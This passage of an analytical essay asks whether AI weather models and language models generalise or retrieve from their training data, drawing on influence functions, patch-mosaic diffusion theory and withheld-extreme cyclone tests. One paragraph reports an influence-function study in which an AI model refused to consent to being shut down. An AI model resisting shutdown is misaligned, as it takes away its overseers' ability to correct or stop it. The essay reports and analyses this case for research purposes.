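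The test rarely gives false alarms, since in 13 dimensions an unrelated state would have a ratio below 0.5 only about once in 8,000 cases. It is therefore good at identifying close copies, but it can't identify other forms of retrieval. For example, a state exactly halfway between two archived days is a blend of the two, but its ratio is 1.

Consecutive states in the archive are also nearly alike. Suppose a model replays a day from 1987 with an error of 5 units, the real weather changed by 4 units before the next archived state, and unrelated days are 30 units apart. If the error and the change are unrelated, the replay is about 6.4 units from that next state. The ratio of the nearest distance to the second-nearest is then 0.78, so the replay passes as new. If the search left out the states just before and after the nearest match, the second-nearest distance would be about 30 and the ratio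 about 0.16. Analog forecasters leave out the most recent days for a similar reason, but Lehmann and colleagues do not mention such an exclusion in their description of the test.

The test would also miss copying in a map stitched together from pieces of past days. If each of 30 equal regions came from a different day, the map would match each of those days over only a thirtieth of its area, so its distance from each would be about 98 percent of the distance between unrelated days. The ratio would therefore be close to 1 even though every value was copied.

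### Mosaics of training patches

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) showed that some image generators do work roughly like this. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image appears. It learns to do this by training on real images with added noise.

A perfectly trained diffusion model could produce only its training images. At each step, the best guess at the clean image is a kernel-weighted average of all the training images. As the noise decreases, almost all the weight shifts to one image, and the model reproduces it. Real diffusion models produce new images, so they must differ from this ideal in some useful way.

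Kamb and Ganguli attribute this to two constraints in convolutional networks, a common type of image network. The network computes each pixel from only a small neighborhood around it, and it applies the same rule everywhere in the image. They derived the best possible noise remover under these constraints. It compares each neighborhood with patches from anywhere in the training images and moves the central pixel toward the central pixels of the closest patches. It can therefore copy different parts of the image from different training images.

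The simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white. With neighborhoods of three by three pixels, the method can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority color of its own neighborhood. There are a huge number of these patterns and only two are in the training set, yet every pixel comes from one of the two training images.

The method needs no training beyond choosing the neighborhood size at each step, and it predicted the outputs of trained networks image by image. When both started from the same noise, its images typically accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in the networks' images, on four sets of small pictures such as handwritten digits and faces. It also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last steps the neighborhoods are only a few pixels wide, so the method fills in each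 part of the picture without regard to how many legs appear elsewhere.

The match fell to 77 percent for a network that also had attention, which connects distant parts of an image. That was still much better than the 48 percent for a method that compared whole images. Networks with attention often seemed to turn the patchwork into a more coherent object.

Locality and a uniform rule may also have made 40 years of weather enough to train a network. A network that exploits these regularities might have learned the local laws, or it might be assembling local analogs. However, unlike a picture, which only has to look plausible, a forecast has to follow from today's weather. Many weather models, including Aurora, also use attention.

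Nobody appears to have tested an AI weather model for patchwork retrieval. Researchers could build Kamb and Ganguli's patch method from the ERA5 archive and check how closely it predicts a network's forecasts, including their errors. GenCast, one of the nine models Lehmann and colleagues studied, would be a natural first choice because it is a diffusion model.

Language models can also partly memorize a passage from the overlapping parts of slightly different versions of it. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes training a model on ten such versions and then testing how well one can tell that the passage was in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ten exact copies gave 0.90 and a single copy gave 0.59. Replacing about a third of the tokens in the copies still gave 0.68.

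### Influence functions

A sentence can depend on a document that shares none of its wording. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how a model's output would change if a training document had slightly more weight. The direct way to find out would be to retrain the model for each document, which would be far too expensive. Researchers instead calculate

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L.

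Here ∇L is the gradient of the model's error on the document, and ∇f is the gradient of the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient of the total training error changes as the weights change. A document has a high score if learning more from it would make the answer more probable. Without H, the score would measure the similarity of two gradients, as Domingos's tangent kernel does.

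For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which is also its prediction for every case. Training on the values 2, 4 and 9 with squared error sets this weight to their average, 5. The influence of the 9 is 9 − 5 = 4. Adding a second copy of the 9 makes the training set a third larger, so the estimated new prediction is 5 + 4/3, or about 6.3. Retraining would give exactly 6. In a large training set, adding one document changes the prediction much less, and the approximation is better.

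Neural networks pose further difficulties. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights, but they had to approximate H, consider only some of the weights and search only part of the training data. They caution that the scores describe small changes around the trained model rather than the result of full retraining.

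Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary of this work, explains that if a model spliced together training passages, the most influential ones should express nearly the same thoughts as its answer. In one test, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. The passages that most influenced a model with 810 million weights shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but were otherwise irrelevant. Those that most influenced a model with 52 billion weights had little wording in common with the answer but had related themes. One came from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which the computer Hal is reluctant to part from its crew. Another described a man close to death in a desert.

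English passages that influenced this answer also influenced its Korean and Turkish translations, and this effect was stronger in larger models. A small share of the training data accounted for most of the influence, but each passage contributed less information than a typical sentence contains. Anthropic therefore concluded that the model did not appear to recite individual training examples.

Shalizi interprets the same evidence differently, using the Clarke passage in slides from 2026 to support the claim that generative AI is information retrieval. The shared theme rules out a search by surface wording, but Shalizi uses "retrieval" to mean following a tradition, as a model does when it objects to being shut down because machines in stories do so. Grosse and colleagues themselves attribute such role-playing to imitation rather than sophisticated planning.

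Another of their findings more clearly supports retrieval as an explanation. Training passages had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the influence fell almost to zero. One would expect this of a system that stores what came next, as an analog archive does.

### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether models use their training data differently for recall and reasoning. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and scored 5 million documents sampled from the training data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 mathematical questions involving two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through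 two points, or simple equations.

The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question's answer. For the smaller model, they found the answer for 55 percent of the factual questions but only 7.4 percent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. Documents ranked below the top 500 did contain answers to individual steps of the arithmetic questions. A search of a random part of the sample found such answers for 13 of the 20 questions.

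Influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed how to solve such problems. One contained a short JavaScript function that calculates the slope from two points, as (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Documents explaining the slope calculation in code or mathematics appeared among the top 100 for all 20 slope questions with the larger model and for 16 with the smaller one.

A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. This correlation was mostly absent for factual questions and for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. Some of the correlation between slope questions came from how the solutions were formatted, but most seemed to come from the procedure.

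The main weakness is the sample, which held only 2.5 billion tokens and may have missed the most influential documents for reasoning if those are rare. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that this could reverse their conclusion, but think it unlikely for such simple arithmetic, especially since the documents they did find were so relevant. In the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a greater share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, which was unexpected because a general procedure should draw on many documents. To explain this, they suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it.

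### Verbatim matches

Exact matching takes much less computation than calculating influence and can cover all the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. For the largest model, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens, including data from later stages of training.

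The tool sorts positions in the training text by the text that follows them, much as a dictionary sorts words, so it can quickly find the longest match starting at any token of an answer. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how relevant their words are to the whole conversation. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

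In one example, an OLMo model solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The tool found one line of the solution, a calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 items from 10, word for word in the training data. This is weak evidence of retrieval, since anyone who solved the problem in the usual notation could write the same line. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the training document caused the output.

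Small changes can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed the variables in code snippets and then searched for the originals. OLMoTrace did well on runs of 7 tokens, but for runs longer than 15 it ranked the true source far lower than a competing method did. The new names broke up the matches, leaving fragments that occurred in many documents.

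### Checking influence by retraining

A match or a high influence score doesn't prove that a document affected the model's output. Removing the documents and retraining the model is a stronger test. Two studies from late 2026 did this with small models.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied 15 points of English grammar, such as the choice between "themselves" and "herself". For each one, they set aside the sentences that directly showed the pattern and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the training text. Removing these sentences reduced accuracy more than removing randomly chosen similar ones, for all 15 points and in all five models they trained. The median extra drop in accuracy was about 12 percentage points.

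Removing sentences that shared many words with the test questions hurt performance less than removing the influential sentences. The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the questions than random ones did, but they met some of the structural conditions for the grammatical pattern 4.7 times as often. A system that retrieved by surface wording would have depended on the shared vocabulary instead.

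In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence scores are accurate. They removed all the sentences they could find that showed a grammatical pattern or supported a fact, and trained a second model without them. For test items that only the first model had learned, they checked whether influence functions could identify the removed sentences. For the easiest grammatical pattern, up to 86 percent of the ten highest-scoring sentences showed that pattern. For facts, at most 35 percent supported the fact in question.

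A fact such as Paris being the capital of France involves two names. In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19 percent of the top sentences for such facts mentioned both names, while 66 percent mentioned just one. Removing the supporting sentences reduced accuracy on facts only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. The filter may have missed some sentences, but models also seem to guess facts from looser associations. Factual recall may therefore be less like looking up a document than Ruis and colleagues' contrast suggests.

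Sindlinger and colleagues also object that earlier studies of pretraining data, including the one by Ruis and colleagues, never explicitly verified that high-scoring documents had the relevant property. For example, a document about slopes might score highly because of its formatting. Ruis and colleagues showed that removing influential examples from a later stage of training reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, but they didn't retrain a model without the slope documents.

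*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that training twice on the same data can produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. A document's influence may therefore differ between training runs.

### Is a borrowed procedure retrieved?

If a model learned from a JavaScript function how to calculate slopes, it still has to put in the right numbers, subtract and divide to find the slope between two new points. The function doesn't contain that answer. One could say that the model retrieved the function, but pure retrieval only copies or averages, so applying the procedure to new numbers is evidence against pure retrieval.

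Whether a rule is a dynamical model depends on whether it gives correct results for cases its source never covered, not on where the rule came from. Richardson took his equations from earlier physicists, but nobody calls numerical weather prediction retrieval for that reason.

Kambhampati could reply that the model has only turned the procedure into retrieval, so that it recalls a template for the solution and then the result of each small step. This is plausible for single-digit arithmetic, since a model may well have memorized that 7 − 4 = 3. But Ruis and colleagues usually didn't find such steps in the most influential documents, which is some evidence against this reply.

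Procedures can also help when there is no relevant content to recall. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models on abstract, structured data before any ordinary text improved their later learning of language, code and mathematics. The abstract data contained no answers to questions about the world, so the improvement can't have come from storing such answers.

The evidence from training data therefore counts against the literal version of approximate retrieval, at least for simple mathematics. It is compatible with Shalizi's broader version, in which models recombine inherited formulas, but a formula that works for any two points is in effect a general rule. We can't tell from influence scores how general the model's version of that formula is. Ruis and colleagues chose problem types that the models already solved at least 80 percent of the time, so a procedure that worked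 only for numbers of familiar sizes could have produced the same results.

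## Weather events left out of the training record

A network may have learned a procedure that works only for cases like those in its training data. To test this, researchers can leave out one kind of event, retrain the network and check whether it can still forecast events of that kind. Climate scientists use the term "gray swan" for weather that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

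### Training without strong cyclones

Tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) range from Category 1 to Category 5, the strongest, and stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centers. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the stronger cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model that works in six-hour steps. They prepared five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015.

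| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Global states with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which roughly means Categories 3 to 5 |
| Random | The same number of states, chosen at random from those without a strong cyclone |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | States with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
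| No strong Atlantic cyclones | States with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

Removing strong cyclones everywhere eliminated a quarter of the data, because the researchers excluded every global state that contained even one. The random set shows whether less data does harm by itself. For each set, the researchers trained five networks from different starting weights, 25 in all, and each took about a week on four processors.

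They then forecast 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa. They call these storms Category 5, although the label applies only within ERA5 and doesn't match the official scale exactly. Each network made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting states.

The winds of Hurricane Lee, one of the 20, rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023. Networks trained on the full or random set forecast this strengthening about a day late, but almost all of their forecasts reached a pressure below 970 hPa. In every forecast by the networks trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened and then slowly strengthened again, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

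The other storms gave similar results. When a forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones had some success on the first day. The strengthening then slowed sharply near 988 hPa, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, these networks predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. The networks trained on the random set did about as well as those trained on the full set, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the failure.

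These errors resemble those of an analog method that averages past outcomes. Suppose a cyclone's pressure is 975 hPa and no tropical low in the archive is below 988 hPa. Averaging would predict that the storm will weaken by at least 13 hPa, while a method that added the average change in past strengthening storms to the current pressure would predict a pressure below 975 hPa. The networks did predict pressures slightly below 988 hPa, however, which averaging can't do.

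The usual measures of accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather, cyclone tracks and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms about as well as the others. Tracks depend mainly on large-scale winds, which aren't rare.

### Strong storms in another ocean

The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many lows below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but these didn't help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Storms in the middle latitudes draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw it from the heat that condensing water vapor releases. Low pressure also goes with strong wind much more consistently in the tropics. The training data therefore had to include similarly low pressures in the same kind of storm.

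Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help the networks. Networks trained without strong Pacific cyclones predicted that all the Pacific test storms would strengthen, whichever day the forecast began, and those trained without strong Atlantic cyclones did the same for the Atlantic test storms. Many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those of networks trained on the full set, but overall they were worse. Sun and colleagues suggest this may be because fewer strong cyclones remained in the training data.

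This is translocation. It surprised the researchers because FourCastNet's input implicitly contains information about location, so the network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean, but it evidently didn't.

Even the networks trained on the full set got part of the physics wrong. In a mature cyclone, the inward force from the pressure difference nearly balances the outward forces from the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. Cyclones in ERA5 have this balance, but the forecast cyclones lacked it within about 200 kilometers of the center, whether or not the training data had included strong cyclones. Forecasting the central pressure well is therefore not evidence that a network has learned the storm's mechanics. It isn't evidence of literal copying either, because a copied ERA5 cyclone would have kept its balance, though blending several cyclones of different sizes could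 have disturbed it.

### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai with about twice as much rain as any in the training data for that area. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines how three AI models forecast it. In ERA5, rainfall over a square of 100 by 100 kilometers around the city peaked at 60 millimeters in 12 hours; the previous maximum was 33. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS forecast a peak of more than 50 millimeters. FuXi got the timing right but forecast only about 25. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts found that its physics-based model had also forecast the event quite accurately.

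The researchers distinguish two ways an AI model could have succeeded, extrapolation and translocation. Extrapolation would mean learning from weaker storms near Dubai how a stronger one would develop there. Translocation would mean learning from storms elsewhere that were at least as strong. They call an event a regional gray swan if the training data contain a similar event of at least the same strength in another region, and a global gray swan otherwise.

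Dubai's storm was a regional gray swan. It came from a mid-latitude low, and similar lows elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere had brought up to 126 millimeters in 12 hours. The humidity and the northward wind each had precedents near Dubai, but together they carried more moisture north than any earlier event there.

To test for translocation, the researchers trained GraphCast further on altered data from 2008 to 2017. They capped rainfall in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 millimeters in 12 hours and left Dubai's data unchanged. They reasoned that this would make no difference if GraphCast had extrapolated from Dubai's own weaker storms. Its rainfall forecast for the 2024 storm fell to slightly above 30 millimeters. It still forecast the winds and pressure patterns correctly, and its global accuracy barely changed.

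This is good evidence that GraphCast forecasts Dubai's rain using what it has learned elsewhere, but weaker evidence that it needs strong storms from elsewhere. The altered data still included strong storms but never showed them bringing more than 30 millimeters of rain, so GraphCast learned a false rule. That rule would also have spoiled any general relation between moisture and rain that GraphCast had learned from moderate storms around the world. Removing the strong storms and retraining from scratch would distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers judged that this would take too much computing for GraphCast.

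Another test for extrapolation used the five heaviest similar rainstorms of 2020 to 2023, which each brought 90 to 100 millimeters in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 millimeters, although its training data included heavier rain from such storms. A model that underestimates events within its training range seems unlikely to extrapolate beyond it. But these forecasts also show that a model can greatly underestimate an event that isn't new.

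Sun and colleagues don't rule out that the models can extrapolate to some extent and that smoothing hid it. Neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, so their forecasts tend to smooth out the heaviest rain, which falls over small areas. FuXi's forecasts are especially smooth at longer range. Its forecast for Dubai rose from about 25 millimeters five days ahead to 44 one day ahead, even though the event was equally unprecedented in both cases.

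In a similar but less closely studied case, four extreme rainstorms hit Hong Kong within eight days in the summer of 2025 and broke the territory's rainfall record. Chan and Kwok (2025), in *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China*, report that global AI models forecast two of the storms well, even a week ahead. A local record doesn't show how the models did this, because their training data may include comparable storms from other regions.

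### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested many more cases. For each grid cell on land outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every value from 2020 that broke one of these records, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heat wave can break records in many neighboring cells and on several days, so there were far fewer separate events.

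The study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over the whole year, the AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES, except that Pangu-Weather did not beat it on temperature. But for record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, the time between making a forecast and the moment it applies to. The results were similar for 2018 and for versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for operational use.

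The AI forecasts were typically too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. HRES also tended to underestimate the largest heat and wind records, but by much less, and its error for cold records hardly changed with the margin. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

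A forecaster's errors can grow linearly with the size of an event even when its predictions have no upper limit. In an invented example, the average temperature at some place is 25 °C and the record is 40 °C. One forecaster never predicts more than the record. Another always predicts 90 percent of the actual difference from the average, so its error is always 10 percent of that difference.

| Actual temperature | Forecast with a cap | Error | Forecast drawn toward the average | Error |
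|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 37 | 0 | 35.8 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 38.5 | 1.5 |
| 43 | 40 | 3 | 41.2 | 1.8 |
| 46 | 40 | 6 | 43.9 | 2.1 |

Both errors grow steadily above 40 °C. The cap causes errors only above the record, while the pull toward the average also affects ordinary hot days. Comparing the models' errors just below and just above the old records would therefore help distinguish the two.

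Training on squared error encourages the second kind of mistake because it favors the average when the outcome is uncertain. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, since HRES's advantage was greatest at short lead times, when there is less uncertainty. Selecting cases in which a record occurred could also favor a model that predicts extremes too often, so Zhang and colleagues examined cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES still did better.

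An event can also be unusual in its course rather than its strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather forecast typhoon tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result for cold spells in Europe and Asia. An AI model forecast the cold spells skillfully three to four weeks ahead, but had less success with an unusual circulation pattern that had few analogs in its training data. A model that relied on retrieval would be expected to show this weakness, but any method that learns from examples tends to do worse where it has few.

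### A pull toward the earlier climate

Because the climate is warming, even ordinary days now differ slightly from those in the training data. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, found that AI weather models and AI climate models, which simulate much longer periods, both produce temperatures too cold for the present climate. The training data are centered about 25 to 30 years before the forecast period, and the researchers consider the errors consistent with a pull toward the average of those data.

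An analog forecaster who averaged outcomes would have the same cold bias. If a region has warmed by 0.25 °C per decade, a forecast that reproduced the training average would be about 0.6 to 0.75 °C too cold. An AI weather model starts from today's warmer atmosphere, so its forecasts should miss only part of the warming.

The cold bias varies with place and season, and the two kinds of AI model behave differently at the extremes of temperature. A simple lookup of past temperatures is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation. A network could also have learned a relation between today's and tomorrow's weather that was accurate for the climate of 1990 but is slightly wrong now. For instance, it might have learned how quickly air cools overnight but not how this changes as greenhouse gases increase.

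### Withheld rainstorms in Texas

Tsao, Chaney and colleagues obtained a more favorable result in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026). Their diffusion model, StormGen, takes the first hours of a rainstorm and generates possible continuations. They used hourly rainfall maps of southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024, produced by a weather model that incorporates observations. Before training, they removed the 96 stretches of rainfall with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017.

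StormGen then generated 32 continuations for each withheld storm. For a typical storm, 34 percent of these came within a factor of 1.25 of both the actual duration and peak. That share did not fall systematically for more severe storms, whereas the AI forecasts of heat, cold and wind got worse the further an event exceeded the record.

For Harvey, the researchers gave StormGen only one hour of rainfall from around landfall. Its 64 continuations lasted between 32 and 96 hours, and the rain came in repeated bursts, as it did in the actual storm. The median forecast for the next 24 hours over two watersheds north of central Houston was 268 millimeters, compared with 168 millimeters in the rainfall maps. A tenth of the continuations had more than about 460 millimeters.

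StormGen had an advantage over FourCastNet because the researchers set it to produce an extreme storm. They didn't give it the withheld storm's duration or intensity, but it didn't have to predict from the first hours that the storm would become extreme. StormGen also tends to make storms too long and too wet, which helps it reach the withheld range.

The training data may also have included individual features of the withheld storms. The researchers removed extreme combinations of duration and intensity, so the data could still have contained long storms with moderate peaks and shorter storms with very high peaks. Combining the duration of the first with the intensity of the second could produce a withheld storm without extending either feature much beyond the record.

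Another comparison provides more direct evidence against simple retrieval. In stochastic storm transposition, an explicit form of translocation, hydrologists move real storms from the surrounding region to the place they are studying. Tsao and colleagues found that, of the most severe 2 percent of real storms, 45 percent had a close counterpart among StormGen's storms, compared with 3 percent among transposed storms and 33 percent in an equally large collection of real storms. StormGen's storms were also about as far from their nearest training examples as unseen real storms were. This makes close copying unlikely, although such distance tests can miss blends of training examples.

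These results are preliminary. According to the supplement, the forecasts in the paper's comparison with another rainfall model are constructed examples. The researchers also say StormGen's storms need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate how often such rain will occur.

### Weak winds for other reasons

FourCastNet is old for this field, and most of the models in the study of weather records produce only a single forecast. Newer models produce a set of possible outcomes and are trained to get the whole range right. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three of these newer models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and 2025. They compared the forecasts with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which also gives a set of outcomes.

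FGN assigned a higher probability to the storm's actual position than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 available for comparison. FGN and the operational version of GenCast also improved more on the physics-based ensemble near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. But both models forecast peak winds that were too weak. Developers had trained both models first on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's operational data, which contain stronger cyclones, yet the forecast intensities remained closer to those in ERA5.

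Even so, the relation between wind and pressure was realistic. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational data. FGN came this close even though its training scores each variable at each place separately and doesn't directly reward a realistic relation between them. The correlation is a looser test than the force balance that FourCastNet failed, and a method that blended whole past storms could also pass it. Chalumeau and colleagues did not withhold strong cyclones from training, so their results don't show whether the models can extrapolate.

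Training data can also cause a network to forecast winds that are too weak. ERA5's grid cells are roughly 28 kilometers across, too coarse to capture a cyclone's strongest winds, so a network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would still underestimate them. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) largely overcame this with WeatherNext Cyclones, described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*. They trained it on both global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones with their measured or estimated wind speeds.

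The model receives the same kind of coarse weather map as earlier AI models, but its average intensity forecasts were more accurate than those of HAFS, a high-resolution physics-based cyclone model. The coarse maps therefore contain much of the information needed to forecast strong winds. Earlier models had learned to reproduce wind speeds that were too low.

### Is failure beyond the record a sign of retrieval?

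The FourCastNet experiment is the strongest of these tests because the researchers controlled what the training data contained. Its result rules out a pure dynamical model, but it doesn't show that FourCastNet predicts by retrieval, because a rule fitted to data can also fail outside the range of that data.

A rule fitted to past cases can predict worse than a lookup when a new case falls outside the record. Suppose each value x in a system is followed by 4x(1 − x), and the archive contains only the values 0.1 and 0.3, which led to 0.36 and 0.84. For a present value of 0.6, a line through these two points predicts 1.56, while copying the outcome of the nearest case gives 0.84. The true next value is 0.96, so the copied outcome is much closer.

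The direction of the error is more informative, because a method that averages past outcomes always errs toward the record, while a fitted line can overshoot, as it does here. AI weather models mostly err toward the record. This suggests something like averaging, but smoothing, squared-error training and coarse data all push forecasts in the same direction. FourCastNet networks trained on the random training set had the same design, the same training method and equally coarse data, and still forecast strong cyclones fairly well, so these other explanations are unlikely for FourCastNet. The tests on heat, cold and wind records have no such control.

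Translocation rules out a lookup that stores separate outcomes for each place. But an analog forecaster who matches local patterns could also use a Pacific typhoon to forecast an Atlantic hurricane. The failure to learn from mid-latitude storms is also consistent with analog forecasting, since a good measure of similarity would separate them from tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues suggest in the Dubai study that apparent geographic translocation may be interpolation inside the network, if it represents similar storms from different regions in similar ways. That could be retrieval with a learned measure of similarity or a general rule for a familiar range of storms, and the present experiments don't distinguish between them.

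Researchers could remove only Category 5 cyclones from the training data, then Categories 4 and 5, then 3 to 5, and measure how quickly the forecasts get worse. A gradual decline would suggest that the network depends on the nearest remaining cases, while a network that had learned a widely applicable rule should lose little accuracy at first. Researchers could also give a local analog method the same training sets, let it search every ocean, and have it add the changes observed in past cases to the present state. If the network trained without strong Pacific cyclones clearly beat this method in the Pacific, translocation would be harder to explain as a search for similar storms.

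### Warnings of unprecedented events

The practical danger for forecasters is that an AI model may predict a familiar kind of storm when an unprecedented one is coming. FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones predicted a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, with no sign that anything was wrong. Sun and colleagues recommend looking for early signs that an AI model is failing. Analog forecasters already have such a sign in the distance between current conditions and the nearest past case.

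Forecasters can first check whether a similar event has occurred anywhere in the training data. A local record, such as Dubai's, is less worrying if stronger storms of the same type have struck other regions. Forecasters have little reason to trust an AI model's estimate of an event's intensity if the event would be the strongest of its kind anywhere. The model may underestimate even an ordinary local record, so when it forecasts a value near the old record, forecasters should consider a considerably worse outcome.

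Running more AI forecasts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Large ensembles can capture rare outcomes better, and WeatherNext Cyclones can produce up to 1,000 forecasts at a time. But when FourCastNet was trained on data without strong cyclones, none of its thousands of forecasts reached the lowest pressures observed. Agreement between different AI models is also weak reassurance. Zhang and colleagues found that the models tend to make errors on the same record-breaking events, and advise weather services to keep running physics-based models alongside them.

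Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies and found that AI models were mostly better at forecasting cyclone tracks and temperature extremes within the range of their training data, while physics-based models tended to do better on intensity and record-breaking events. The evidence on record-breaking events is still limited, and newer AI systems such as WeatherNext Cyclones already beat a leading physics-based model on cyclone intensity. A forecaster might therefore rely on an AI model for a cyclone's track, but take a physics-based forecast of exceptional strength seriously even if the AI model disagrees.

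How much a missed extreme matters also depends on the cost of a false alarm. Messori and colleagues describe a comparison in which HRES detected more extremes and AIFS raised fewer false alarms. HRES was therefore more valuable where protection was cheap compared with the possible losses, as when emergency supplies are moved in advance. AIFS was more valuable where protection was expensive, which may be the case for evacuating a city.

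Developers could also add simulated extremes to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The simulated storm instead followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. FourCastNet's success with strong cyclones in its training data suggests that adding simulated storms could help if they are realistic. Nobody can check their realism against observations, because the storms never occurred, so forecasters would still depend on the physics of the model that produced them.

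## Language tasks changed so that stored answers no longer fit

Outside researchers can rarely retrain a large language model without certain texts, as Sun and colleagues retrained FourCastNet without strong cyclones, but they can change the questions they ask it. They take a problem that models solve well, keep its logic, and change the names, the numbers or a convention such as the number base, so that a stored answer no longer fits but a general method still works.

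### One puzzle in two vocabularies

Blocksworld is a standard puzzle in research on automated planning. A hand that can hold one block at a time has to rearrange blocks on a table, some of them stacked. *PlanBench* (2022), from Kambhampati's group, tests language models on such puzzles. The group also wrote a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but changes the words. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) gives one problem in both versions, shortened here.

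| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Blue is on orange. Red, orange and yellow are on the table. Red, blue and yellow are clear. The hand is empty. | b craves c. Planet a, c and d. Province a, b and d. Harmony. |
| Goal | Orange is on blue. | c craves b. |
| Solution | Unstack blue from orange, put down blue, pick up orange, stack orange on blue. | Feast b from c, succumb b, attack c, overcome c from b. |

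In the disguised version, "craves" means "is on top of", "province" means that a block has nothing on it, "planet" means that a block is on the table, and "harmony" means that the hand is empty. The prompt explains what each action requires and changes, so a solver doesn't have to guess the rules.

Valmeekam and colleagues gave the models 600 problems of each kind, with three to five blocks. The table shows how many each solver got right without first seeing a worked example.

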